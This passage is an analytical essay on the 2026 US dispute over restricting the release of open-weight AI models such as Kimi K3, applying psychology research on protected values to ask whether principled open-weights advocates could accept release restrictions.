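# Protected values and negotiating release restrictions with principled open-weights advocates

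## Open weights, release restrictions and the dispute of 2026

An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. In 2026, whether developers should remain free to do this with their most capable systems became a public fight in the United States. Many defenders of open weights argue from price, competition or national advantage, while principled advocates defend open weights as a moral requirement, not only as useful or profitable. Psychologists call a value protected when its holder says that no benefit, however large, could justify giving it up. In experiments with other populations, offering people money to give up such a value sometimes made them refuse more firmly. If some advocates hold openness as a protected value, the usual offers in policy bargaining, such as money, contracts and legal protection,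 could fail with them or do harm.

### What publishing weights does

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them until the model's outputs are close enough to what the developer wants, and the final weights determine how it turns an input into an answer. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the dispute, has 2.8 trillion of them. *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM, notes that a person who opened the file would learn little from it. However, a person with the right computers can run the model. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

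The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives customers access through a website, an app or a programming interface. This lets the developer keep some control over how the model is used. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, screens queries for signs of hacking or weapons work and can shut an account, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Nobody screens queries or shuts accounts when people run a downloaded copy of a model on their own computers.

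Open weights provide less than open source, although politicians and reporters often use the terms interchangeably. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that open source traditionally gives people the materials to study, modify and rebuild a system, and the freedom to use and share it. For an AI model, those materials include the training data and training code, which most developers of open-weight models keep secret. Recipients can run the model and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it was trained on. Licences also differ widely, and some forbid certain uses, so the word "open" does not settle what recipients may do with a model. Advocates who defend open weights in the name of open source are therefore defending less than the older software movement asked for.

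Publication is also final. The developer can take the file off its website and write a stricter licence for the next version, but it cannot recall the copies that other people hold. Users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) contrast this with a radio on a cell tower, which an engineer can find and remove. Users can also often strip out a model's safeguards, and the two committees put the cost of doing so for one strong Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

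Because release is final, a developer who wrongly publishes a model cannot undo the mistake. Defenders of openness can answer that delay also does permanent harm, since nobody can recover the research that outsiders failed to do in the meantime or the market position lost to a closed rival. Even so, a developer who withholds a model can still decide to publish it later.

### Forms of restriction

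A release restriction is any rule or agreement that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights. The main forms are these:

- A prohibition bars developers from publishing the weights of some class of models at all.
- Testing before release makes publication wait until a government body or an outside laboratory has examined what the model can do.
- A delay holds the weights back for a fixed time or until some condition is met, as in staged release, where a model begins closed and becomes more accessible as its developer gains assurance of its safety.
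- A use-limited licence leaves the weights on public offer but forbids certain uses, or makes certain users negotiate a separate agreement first.
- Access without download lets outsiders work with a model on the developer's machines while the weights stay there.

These restrictions require advocates to give up very different things. Under a licence, even someone who intends to break the terms has the file. Access without download can give a researcher nearly everything a study needs, but it does not provide the downloadable weights that "open weights" refers to. An advocate could accept a three-month test and reject a prohibition without being inconsistent, so it makes little sense to ask whether they accept "restrictions" in general.

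Rules about who may buy, host or use a model after publication are separate from restrictions on its release. If a government forbids its agencies to run a Chinese model, the weights remain as available as before. In 2026 the American press tended to call both kinds of rule a ban, but most of the rules Washington considered were about use.

### The letter of July 2026

On 17 July, Beijing time, the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model was the largest open-weight system in the world and approached the performance of Fable, Anthropic's leading closed model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Shares in AI companies fell before Moonshot had published the weights.

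Days later, on 20 July, parts of the administration were reviving earlier attempts at a de facto ban on foreign open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* lists the options, which dated back to 2025: adding Chinese laboratories to a sanctions list, issuing official security warnings, and an executive order imposing security requirements and liability on American companies that host the models. Advisers who preferred lighter regulation had blocked the first drafts, but Kimi K3 and White House staff changes strengthened their opponents.

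Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* calls the charge technically weak and cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the dates left too little time for Fable to have had much effect. The security case against Kimi K3 was not strong either. On 23 July the British and American government testing institutes published a joint evaluation that placed the model's skill at cyberattack significantly below that of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

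The industry answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft shepherded the text. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, became its best-known supporter. Twenty-five organisations initially signed, including large technology companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir), developers of open models such as Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models, also signed, as did Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, which have roots in free software.

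The signatories asked policymakers for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods. They also asked government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and lawmakers to treat distillation as a normal technique, with narrower legal remedies for actual misappropriation. Their reasons were mostly practical: lower costs, more competition among suppliers, and customers who control their own data and can leave a provider. On security, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that having many outsiders examine a model uncovers more flaws.

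The signatories also conceded that weights, once released, are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The letter's supporters and critics therefore agree that release is irreversible, but disagree about what follows from it. The signatories concluded that prohibition is the wrong response. Their word "premature" leaves room for a later restriction, and elsewhere in the letter they speak well of protections that address "real and demonstrated harms". Read literally, the letter does not reject every compromise, though a text that 25 organisations can all sign will tend to be milder than what some of them believe.

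The list of signatories grew fast. By 25 July, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32, including Cisco, GitHub and OpenAI. Google joined that weekend. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, including Amazon. Microsoft's figure for 3 August was more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and replied on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban.

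Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 that same Monday, and from then on even Moonshot could not have withdrawn the model. Officials had debated it for ten days while it existed only on Moonshot's computers, but even then an American release restriction would have had no force over a company in Beijing.

### Policy since the letter

The first decision favoured the signatories. In June President Trump had signed an order for a voluntary programme under which the government may examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August White House officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. But according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), people familiar with the plan expected that an open-weight model could still face review after a leap in capability.

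On 1 September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. The bill would encourage the use of American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The security argument then grew stronger. In July Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability. In late September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August by the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits on its own at about the level of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic's account should be treated with care because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but the US National Institute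 of Standards and Technology also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

The government's response still targeted the use of models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, there was no blanket ban and the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its Entity List over distillation. An order made public that month did bar the models of one Chinese company, DeepSeek, from federal civilian systems. On 20 November the two House committees proposed excluding all Chinese-developed models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also recommended a national initiative to produce American open-weight models. Neither the October order nor these proposals would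 stop anyone from publishing weights.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with a sponsor from each party, deals with risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports for developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a threshold based on the scale of training, so the bill would presumably cover large enough developers of open weights too. The bill's text was still being rewritten in late November. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the direction of AI law in the new Congress as unclear. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026,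 *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### Three kinds of defender

The parties to the dispute would respond to an offer in quite different ways. Companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many of the letter's backers would like to see Anthropic and OpenAI lose market power, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* observes. The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI, which signed the letter, was privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Commercial interests like these can be bargained over. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* even drafts a contract under which laboratories that want protection from antitrust law would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a schedule, each after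 an independent risk evaluation. Whether or not the terms are good, it would be normal to offer them to a company.

Governments, including those of China and the United States, support openness as a means to their own ends and can drop it when it no longer serves them. The House committees describe China's open releases as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on its technology, and add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its best models. The committees' proposed remedy is an American supply of open weights.

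This may not be true of the principled advocates. Some of their arguments appear in the general debate. According to Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the clearest case for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power and treating the technology as a public good. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* lists liberty among the things that restriction would endanger. Making such arguments does not show how firmly a person holds them, or whether a large enough benefit would change their mind. The groups also overlap, because a company that profits from open models can employ engineers who would defend them even at a loss.

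The following sections are about whether principled advocates can agree to a release restriction, and on what terms. The pessimistic argument, that there is nothing to negotiate, has two premises. The first, that openness is a protected value for these advocates, is unproven, because no known study has measured protected values among open-weights advocates. The second, that people do not trade protected values, depends on what psychologists mean when they call a value protected.

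## What makes a value protected

Public agencies often ask people how much money a forest or a species is worth to them, and some people refuse to name a figure. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca addressed this problem in *Protected Values* (1997), which defined protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions. Someone with an ordinary value for forests cares how much forest is left, while someone with a protected value also cares about taking no part in its destruction.

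Suppose the head of a small laboratory has finished a capable model. A buyer offers to pay her not to publish the weights, and she says she would not withhold them for any sum. She may hold openness as a protected value, but people also say such things for other reasons.

### Five predicted properties

Baron and Spranca derived five properties from the idea that a protected value is a rule about action. If a rule forbids an act, breaking it once is already wrong, so holders should care less than other people about the amount of harm. Bartels (2007) gives the example of extinction in *Accounting for Some of the Flexiblity of Morally-Motivated Judgment and Decision Making*. Holders are more likely than others to judge that causing the loss of one species is as wrong as causing the loss of five. Similarly, the developer would find it about as bad to withhold one model as to withhold five.

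Such a rule also governs the holder's own conduct, whatever other people do. Baron and Spranca tested this by asking about shares in a company that does the objectionable thing. Another buyer will take the last share if you don't, and your purchase does not affect the price. People with protected values tend to think that buying it is still wrong. Similarly, the developer would refuse the money even if she knew that a rival would publish an equally good model tomorrow on the same terms, so that the public would lose almost nothing if she accepted.

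People who hold a protected value should also regard the rule as a moral obligation that binds even those who reject it. They should feel angry at the thought of a trade and tend to deny, through wishful thinking, that one is necessary. The developer might insist that openness never reduces safety. But denial is hard to diagnose because the belief may be correct. The signatories of the July letter argued that openness improves security, and an advocate who agrees with them may have reached that view by weighing the evidence.

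In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that all five properties correlated with resistance to trade-offs. The correlations held even when subjects could not tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so a wish to advertise their commitment cannot explain all of the result. Anger does not seem to be the whole explanation either. *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009) reports that experimenters could change people's apparent emotional responses without changing their protected values. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), who call such values sacred, give outrage a larger role.

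In *Protected Values in Malaysia, Singapore, and the United States*, Lim and Baron (1997) tested whether these properties accompany any strong opposition. They gave 230 students a list of 20 actions, such as exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each action, the students said that they did not oppose it, that it should not be allowed "unless the benefits are great enough", or that it should not be allowed under any circumstances. Lim and Baron counted only the last answer as a protected value. The table shows the share of students who agreed with further statements about the action, and how angry they said they felt, on average.

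| Statement about the action | Not opposed | Opposed | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worse if twice as many people do it | 43% | 50% | 36% |
| Nobody should invest in companies or governments that do it | 34% | 51% | 84% |
| It would be wrong even where everyone thought it fine | 40% | 62% | 87% |
| People must try to stop it, even if they think they need not | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Those who say it is necessary are serving their own interests | 60% | 60% | 85% |
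| Anger, from 1 to 7 | 3.29 | 3.25 | 4.29 |

Protection seems to be more than the far end of opposition, because the row on quantity doesn't keep moving in the same direction from left to right. Opponents who would accept a large enough benefit were the most likely to say that doubling the number of offenders made things worse, and absolute opponents were the least likely.

Indifference to quantity is weak evidence on its own that a value is protected, because people often ignore quantity when they value ordinary goods. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, describes a large survey in which people would pay only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. A developer who seems not to care whether a proposed delay lasts three months or three years may just not have thought about the length.

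### An infinite price and a very high one

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) defines protected values in economic terms. The marginal rate of substitution between two goods is the amount of one that makes up for losing a unit of the other. For a protected value this rate is infinite, so no amount of money makes up for the loss.

Let m be the developer's money in millions of dollars and q the number of models she withholds. If she has a strong but finite preference for openness, her utility could be

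U = m − 500q.

Suppose an open-weights advocate considers each withheld model as bad as losing $500 million. She would refuse $499 million to accept the withholding of one model, but she would take $600 million and consider herself $100 million better off. If her value is protected, no finite sum is enough. She prefers whichever option withholds fewer models, and considers money only when the numbers are equal.

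An observer can't tell the two versions of the developer apart until someone offers more than $500 million. No number of refusals can prove that the rate is infinite, because the developer might accept the next offer. Researchers therefore ask people whether an act would be unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits", and the results depend on how seriously people mean their answers.

The two versions of the developer differ more sharply when withholding the model is only a risk. Suppose the buyer offers a contract with a one in ten million chance of ever obliging her to withhold it, and she judges risks by their expected cost. With a finite rate, that cost is $500 million divided by ten million, or $50, so she should sign for $51. With an infinite rate, the expected cost is infinite however small the chance, so she should refuse even a billion dollars.

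Infinite values also don't work in the arithmetic that public agencies rely on. If one person in a thousand says a forest is worth an infinite amount to them, the average is infinite, whatever the other 999 say. If two people hold opposed infinite values, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Baron and Leshner add that nobody could live by such a value, because protecting one thing without limit would take everything a person has.

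The formula covers only part of the theory. A person could have an infinite rate of substitution and still think that withholding five models is worse than withholding one. Indifference to quantity follows from the further claim that the value is a rule about acts. Someone could refuse every offer without treating the value as such a rule.

### Other reasons for refusing any sum

The developer's words rule out a trade for money but not for other benefits, and people distinguish between the two. In Baron and Leshner's second experiment, 50 subjects said when they would accept various objectionable acts. They accepted economic benefit as a justification in 11% of cases, saving a human life in 30%, and preventing a global problem in 23%. A developer who turns down every payment might still withhold the model to prevent an epidemic. In that case, openness would not be a protected value for her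 in the full sense, which rules out trades for any kind of benefit.

Her refusal could also express a moral conviction, the psychologist Linda Skitka's term for an attitude that people experience as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, not of taste or convention. People can hold a conviction sincerely and believe it applies everywhere, yet still set it aside when enough is at stake. In Lim and Baron's study, some students opposed an action but would accept it for a great enough benefit. Of these students, 62% thought the action would be wrong even in a country where everyone approved of it. So an advocate who calls openness a moral matter tells a negotiator something about their reasons, but little about whether they would accept a trade.

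Deontological rules are closer to protected values. As Bartels explains, deontology holds that moral rules make some acts obligatory or impermissible and outweigh good consequences. But people often leave room for exceptions. Baron and Leshner's subjects said in 28% of cases that an act was unacceptable as a general rule but that "we should make exceptions to it if we are sure enough". In another 9% they said that justified exceptions exist but that people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act. A developer who reasons this way might agree that some future model should stay unpublished, and refuse release restrictions only because she does not trust anyone to identify that model. She would not change her mind for a larger payment, but she could if tests improved.

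Finally, she may be bargaining. Baron and Leshner note that negotiators often claim protected values as a ploy, and that exaggeration is almost expected at the start of a negotiation. Lim and Baron looked for posturing by asking whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public discussion. Agreement was slightly higher for protected values than for ordinary opposition (50% against 43%), but the difference was reversed for nine of the 20 actions. The students therefore do not seem to have been mainly posturing. Unlike a developer negotiating with a buyer, they also had nothing to gain from it.

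Her behaviour would not settle whether her value is protected either. Someone can hold a protected value for endangered species and still buy products that harm them, then feel guilty when the inconsistency becomes apparent. If the developer once kept a model closed to please an investor, she may have broken her own rule without giving it up.

### Challenging the refusal

Baron and Leshner suspected that many absolute answers are overgeneralisations. People agree that all apples are red because no green apple comes to mind, and they may agree that nothing justifies destroying a rainforest because they have not thought of a cure for malaria. If so, a simple challenge should be enough to make them treat the value as less absolute.

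In Experiment 1, Leshner interviewed 50 students about 13 situations, such as felling an old-growth forest or building a water system with pipes that contain lead. For each one, the students said whether it was never acceptable, no matter how great the benefits, or acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They gave the absolute answer 57% of the time. Leshner then suggested that some of these values might not really be protected, and asked the students to imagine benefits that would make each act acceptable. They managed this for 53% of their absolute answers. But when she invited them to revise, they changed only about 10% of the absolute answers, so they kept most of those for which they had just imagined an exception.

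These numbers could mean that protected values are fragile, because people can name an exception to about half of them when asked, or that they are robust, because people still hold nine in ten afterward. The second reading deserves more weight than Baron and Leshner give it, since people who change an answer may do so partly to please the interviewer. But the students who kept their answers may still have accepted their own counterexamples, taking "never" in its usual conversational sense, which allows a few far-fetched exceptions.

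Later experiments found larger effects when people found a counterexample. In Experiment 3, which also offered subjects a range of qualified answers, they found counterexamples for 34% of the protected values that the questionnaire challenged. They stopped treating 40% of those values as protected, compared with 5% of the values for which they found no counterexample. In Experiment 4, subjects had to think about half of the items, and their protected answers on those items fell from 48% to 34%. The share barely changed on the other items, from 46% to 47%, so people did not apply the lesson from one value to another.

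Most of the counterexamples that holders gave in Experiment 4 traded some of the protected thing for more of it, such as giving up some lives to save more lives, or some species to save more species. The equivalent for the developer would be to withhold one model if that kept many others open. The questionnaire may have encouraged such answers, because it had just shown the subjects several similar trades.

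Experiment 5 set protected values against each other. Subjects imagined that they were president and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief and the enforcement of civil rights law. If protected values were literally infinite, these conflicts should produce deadlock, but in 66% of them subjects did not think it immoral to cut either programme. Subjects gave one value priority about as often for protected values (53%) as for ordinary ones (57%). They were more likely to say that choices between protected values can always be avoided (23% against 12%), which fits the denial that Baron and Spranca predicted.

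The last two experiments tested whether people with protected values respond to the probability of harm, as in the one in ten million contract. In Experiment 6, subjects acted as regulators of a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as deaths from allergy or the extinction of wild species. Subjects who said that a given harm was acceptable only if there was no chance of it still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 7.5%. People without protected values approved it in 86% and 34% of the same cases, so both groups responded to the odds.

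To test whether people treat very small chances as zero, Experiment 7 also varied the amount of harm, from one occurrence to 125, on issues such as the clear-cutting of a square mile of forest. The amount of harm influenced people with protected values about as much as people without them. Subjects accepted a one-in-ten-million risk of a single occurrence more than half of the time, even for values they had called protected.

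Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They suggested that negotiators could ask each other for counterexamples, and could start from small or improbable violations. They also warned that a value may stay very strong after it stops being absolute. A developer who admits that she would withhold a model to stop an epidemic no longer treats open release as absolute, but she may still want more in return for a restriction than anyone can offer.

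It is uncertain how far this applies to advocates of open weights. The subjects were mostly students, paid a few dollars to answer questions about causes that few of them are likely to have worked on. Unlike the Israelis and Palestinians in later experiments on offers of payment, they had nothing at stake. Baron and Leshner's explanation is that people have not thought of the exceptions, but an advocate who has argued about open weights for years has probably heard the example of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. If she still says "never", she will learn nothing new from being asked to imagine a counterexample.

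### Holders who resisted framing

A second line of research found that protected values are hard to shift. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, tested whether people with protected values respond to framing, a change in how a choice is described that leaves the outcomes the same. People generally respond to framing, even on moral questions. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgement and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation in studies that compared separate groups, along with signs of publication bias.

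Tanner and Medin gave 78 students four environmental scenarios, each offering a choice between acting and doing nothing. In one, contaminated water threatens the health of 720 children. A vaccination campaign will save 240 of them for certain, while doing nothing gives a one-third chance that all are saved and a two-thirds chance that none are. Other students read the same outcomes described as losses, with 480 children certain to be harmed. For some groups, acting was the risky option and doing nothing was the certain one.

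Afterwards the students answered questions about their values. Tanner and Medin compared the 31 who expressed protected values in three or four scenarios with the 21 who did so in one or none. The students with few protected values showed the usual reversal. When outcomes were described as gains, they chose to act 69% of the time if acting was the safe option and 13% if it was the gamble. When outcomes were described as losses, the figures were 31% and 69%. The students with many protected values preferred to act under every description, choosing to do so 80% and 56% of the time for gains, and 69% and 58% for losses.

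Tanner and Medin's word "immune" is too strong for a sample of this size. With 31 people spread over four conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant overall, but it was clear in only one of the four scenarios. Bartels, who trained with Medin, later found the opposite pattern in two studies. Changes in what people attended to and how they pictured the problem affected morally motivated choices more than other choices.

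Even so, the experiment does not contradict Baron and Leshner's as directly as it seems to, because the two pairs of researchers applied different kinds of pressure. Reframing only describes the same outcomes in new words, whereas a counterexample gives people a reason they had not considered. Someone who decides by a rule should therefore ignore the reframing but may well accept the counterexample. The developer could refuse a six-month delay whether it is described as "time gained for safety" or "six months of lost research", and still admit an exception when someone describes a case she had overlooked.

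The researchers also measured different things. Baron and Leshner asked about prohibitions, meaning acts that are unacceptable however great the benefits. Tanner and Medin asked about duties, using the statement "People should do this no matter how small the benefits." Someone could agree that a clean-up is worthwhile even for a small gain and still give it up for enough money. The wording may also explain another disagreement, over acts and omissions. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that people with protected values are especially averse to harmful acts, compared with equally harmful failures to act. Tanner and Medin's high group preferred to act, and often explained that they had an obligation to.

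This difference matters for open weights because publishing a model is an act and withholding it is an omission. If the developer holds a prohibition, such as "nobody may forbid the sharing of models", she should object most to a government that bans release, and may not mind much if another laboratory keeps its weights private. If she holds a duty, such as "whoever builds a model must share it", then that laboratory is also doing wrong, and she would be too if she accepted a voluntary delay. Tanner and Medin's students resemble the developer who holds a duty more than the one who holds a prohibition.

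To test whether both results are right, researchers would have to ask the same people both kinds of question about the same issue, then vary the wording for some and ask others for counterexamples. If strong holders gave the same answers regardless of wording but revised them after thinking of an exception, the two papers would be consistent. If neither changed their answers, Baron and Leshner's result would apply mainly to people who say "never" without having thought about it much.

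## Whether advocates hold openness as a protected value

Advocates of open software have been explaining their position for more than forty years, and their writing and actions can partly substitute for a measurement of their values. The relevant evidence includes whether they argue from duty or from consequences, whether they name an exception, and what they have given up for their position. An advocate who names a danger level at which developers should withhold weights is not an absolutist, however firmly they object to restrictions below that level. Not naming an exception is much weaker evidence that an advocate is an absolutist, because people who write to persuade the public rarely list the cases that count against their position.

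### The free software movement

The free software movement began in 1983 and holds that users should control the programs they run. This requires four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share exact copies, and to share modified ones. In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, the movement's founder, Richard Stallman, calls a program that lacks any of them unjust. When people ask him about the "advantages" of free software, he objects that the word is too weak for a matter of freedom.

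His case rests on a narrow duty. He writes that distributing a program without the freedoms wrongs its users, but "choosing not to distribute the program does not mistreat anyone". Someone who keeps a program private misses a chance to do good, which he distinguishes from doing wrong. By this rule, the head of the small laboratory in the earlier example could leave her model unpublished permanently. But she would do wrong if she sold copies that customers could not change or pass on. She would also do wrong if she let customers use the model only on her servers, because she would then control their computing.

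The rule therefore forbids some release restrictions but not others. A voluntary delay does not break it, but offering access without download does, at least for people who want to use the model for their own work. A legal prohibition would also break it, because it would stop people who already have a model from sharing copies, which is one of the four freedoms. A negotiated delay is harder to classify, because Stallman also thinks it is wrong to promise not to share, and worse to keep that promise than to break it. He is writing about users who accept proprietary licences, but a developer who applied the same reasoning to her own release might delay it and still refuse to sign a contract requiring the delay.

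Stallman is much stricter about licences that forbid certain uses. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he first argues from consequences. He says that a state that practises torture will ignore a licence that forbids it. He adds that if every developer banned whatever they disapproved of, users would have to check hundreds of licences before each task, and most would switch to proprietary systems. He then argues that such licences are wrong as well as useless, because developers should not have that power over other people, and concludes that the freedom to run a program "must be complete".

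In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation, the movement's main organisation, applied this reasoning to AI. Its licensing manager condemned "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid uses such as surveillance and crime prediction, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical and Nonfree*. The foundation considers a use-limited licence one of the worst restrictions, though a negotiator might think it the mildest available because the weights stay publicly available.

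Stallman accepts some limits outside the licence. He agrees that the law binds users whatever the licence says, so a fraudster who uses free software still commits a crime. He also says developers may decide which functions to build. A laboratory could therefore leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training and release the model under a free licence without breaking any of his rules.

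The foundation has named one exception, which concerns training data rather than weights. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force (2025), it said that developers may have "valid moral reasons for not releasing training data", such as patients' privacy. It would still call the application nonfree, but using it "could be ethically excusable" for work that is vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The application's software would have to be free, and users would need a reasonable way to retrain the model. The foundation's 2025 slides for FOSDEM, a free-software conference, also leave open a moral question about using machine-learning applications, under the heading "Questions to answer". The foundation therefore lets health and privacy outweigh one part of openness, but neither text describes a model too dangerous to publish.

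An essay from the GNU Project, which Stallman founded to build a free operating system, comes closest to rejecting every restriction. It warns that any attempt to block the sharing of information, "no matter why", leads to the same harsh methods. But this is a prediction about enforcement, so someone who believed it could still accept a restriction that didn't need harsh methods.

Stallman asks supporters to accept real inconvenience by refusing some nonfree programs, even briefly and even on other people's computers. The foundation has also tried to keep money from changing its values. In a statement excerpted in Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, it credits its governance with stopping companies from paying thousands of people to join and change its goals, which makes the organisation hard to buy regardless of what individual members would accept.

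In March 2026, during the settlement of a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, the Free Software Foundation found that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book whose copyright the foundation holds. It called on the company to share the complete model and its training inputs with every user, according to Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright*. The request fits the foundation's principles, but making it in public required little sacrifice, so it doesn't show how much money the foundation would turn down.

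The foundation is therefore plausibly absolutist in opposing licences that limit use. But it is an unusual advocate for open weights, because it considers a model nonfree if the developer keeps the training data secret, as most developers of open-weight models do.

### Mixed and practical grounds

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, defends openness both on principle and for its benefits. In its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James calls the freedoms to use, study, modify and share the movement's "core tenets" and credits them with software worth $8.8 trillion to its users. She endorses the business case that companies made for open weights in the summer, and adds that full open source would serve users better. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) relies almost entirely on arguments about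 adoption, cost and control. Neither piece makes an exception for dangerous models or rules one out. Both are meant to win over readers who may care more about money than principle, so they do not show what the initiative would do if openness no longer made financial sense.

The initiative's definition of open source AI is more revealing. It requires the weights, the code, and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built the data. Accepting an account in place of the data is a concession that the Free Software Foundation refused to make. A commenter on the initiative's own forum welcomed that refusal and called it consistent (*FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*). The initiative can therefore settle for less than full openness, unless it never thought the data essential.

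Debian, a volunteer project that builds a free operating system, wants everything it distributes to be free, including the artwork in games, while many similar projects apply such rules only to code, according to *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025). In the same exchange, Stefano Zacchiroli, a former leader of the project, called non-open data "less nasty" than non-free code. This suggests that he would give up open data before free code, but it does not show that he would trade away either, because a person can rank two wrongs and still refuse to commit them.

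In *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, Denver Gingerich (2026) of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, also weighs a trade-off. He sees "a huge number of issues" with language models, but finds it hard to ignore how much they help people regain control of devices that manufacturers have locked. Both sides of this trade-off concern users' freedom. Most of the students in Baron and Leshner's fourth experiment similarly weighed a protected value against itself when they looked for exceptions to their own.

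Other advocates argue mainly from consequences. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, predicts that strict licensing of AI models would probably fail or do harm by concentrating power. He calls the balance between defending society and empowering it to defend itself "delicate", and wants responses that can evolve as people learn more. Someone who opposes a restriction because it would probably fail has a reason to support it if it turns out to work. Howard also appeals to Enlightenment values, so his prediction may not be his only reason for opposing strict licensing.

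The Cato Institute is even further from absolutism. It says that open and closed models are "not inherently better or worse", and it objects to government favouring either. That objection would not apply to a safety rule that treated both equally, though Cato might still oppose the rule because it generally dislikes regulation.

Among these advocates, only the Free Software Foundation and Stallman state a rule that sounds absolute, and it concerns the terms on which people receive software. None of the advocates says that every developer must publish every model. But this is a small, prominent group, so we can't infer from it how many less prominent advocates would say "never".

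### What usage figures leave out

Data covering larger numbers of people describe only what they publish and download. The Open Source Initiative cites Stanford's AI Index, which counted over five million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads. These totals include activity by hobbyists, students and large companies, so they don't measure the number of principled advocates.

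Mozilla's figures, which the initiative also cites, show that open models account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. This gap may not reflect a sacrifice for the sake of openness, since a company may give away a model to sell computing power or to hurt a rival. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence that the initiative has approved. The initiative takes this as a sign that developers want to signal openness in the way their community expects, but they could want that without any moral commitment.

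These numbers don't show whether a developer would withhold a model for money, to save lives, or under no circumstances. A survey of contributors' motives would not be enough either, because an absolutist and a person with a strong preference could give the same reasons.

### When "never" is a tactic

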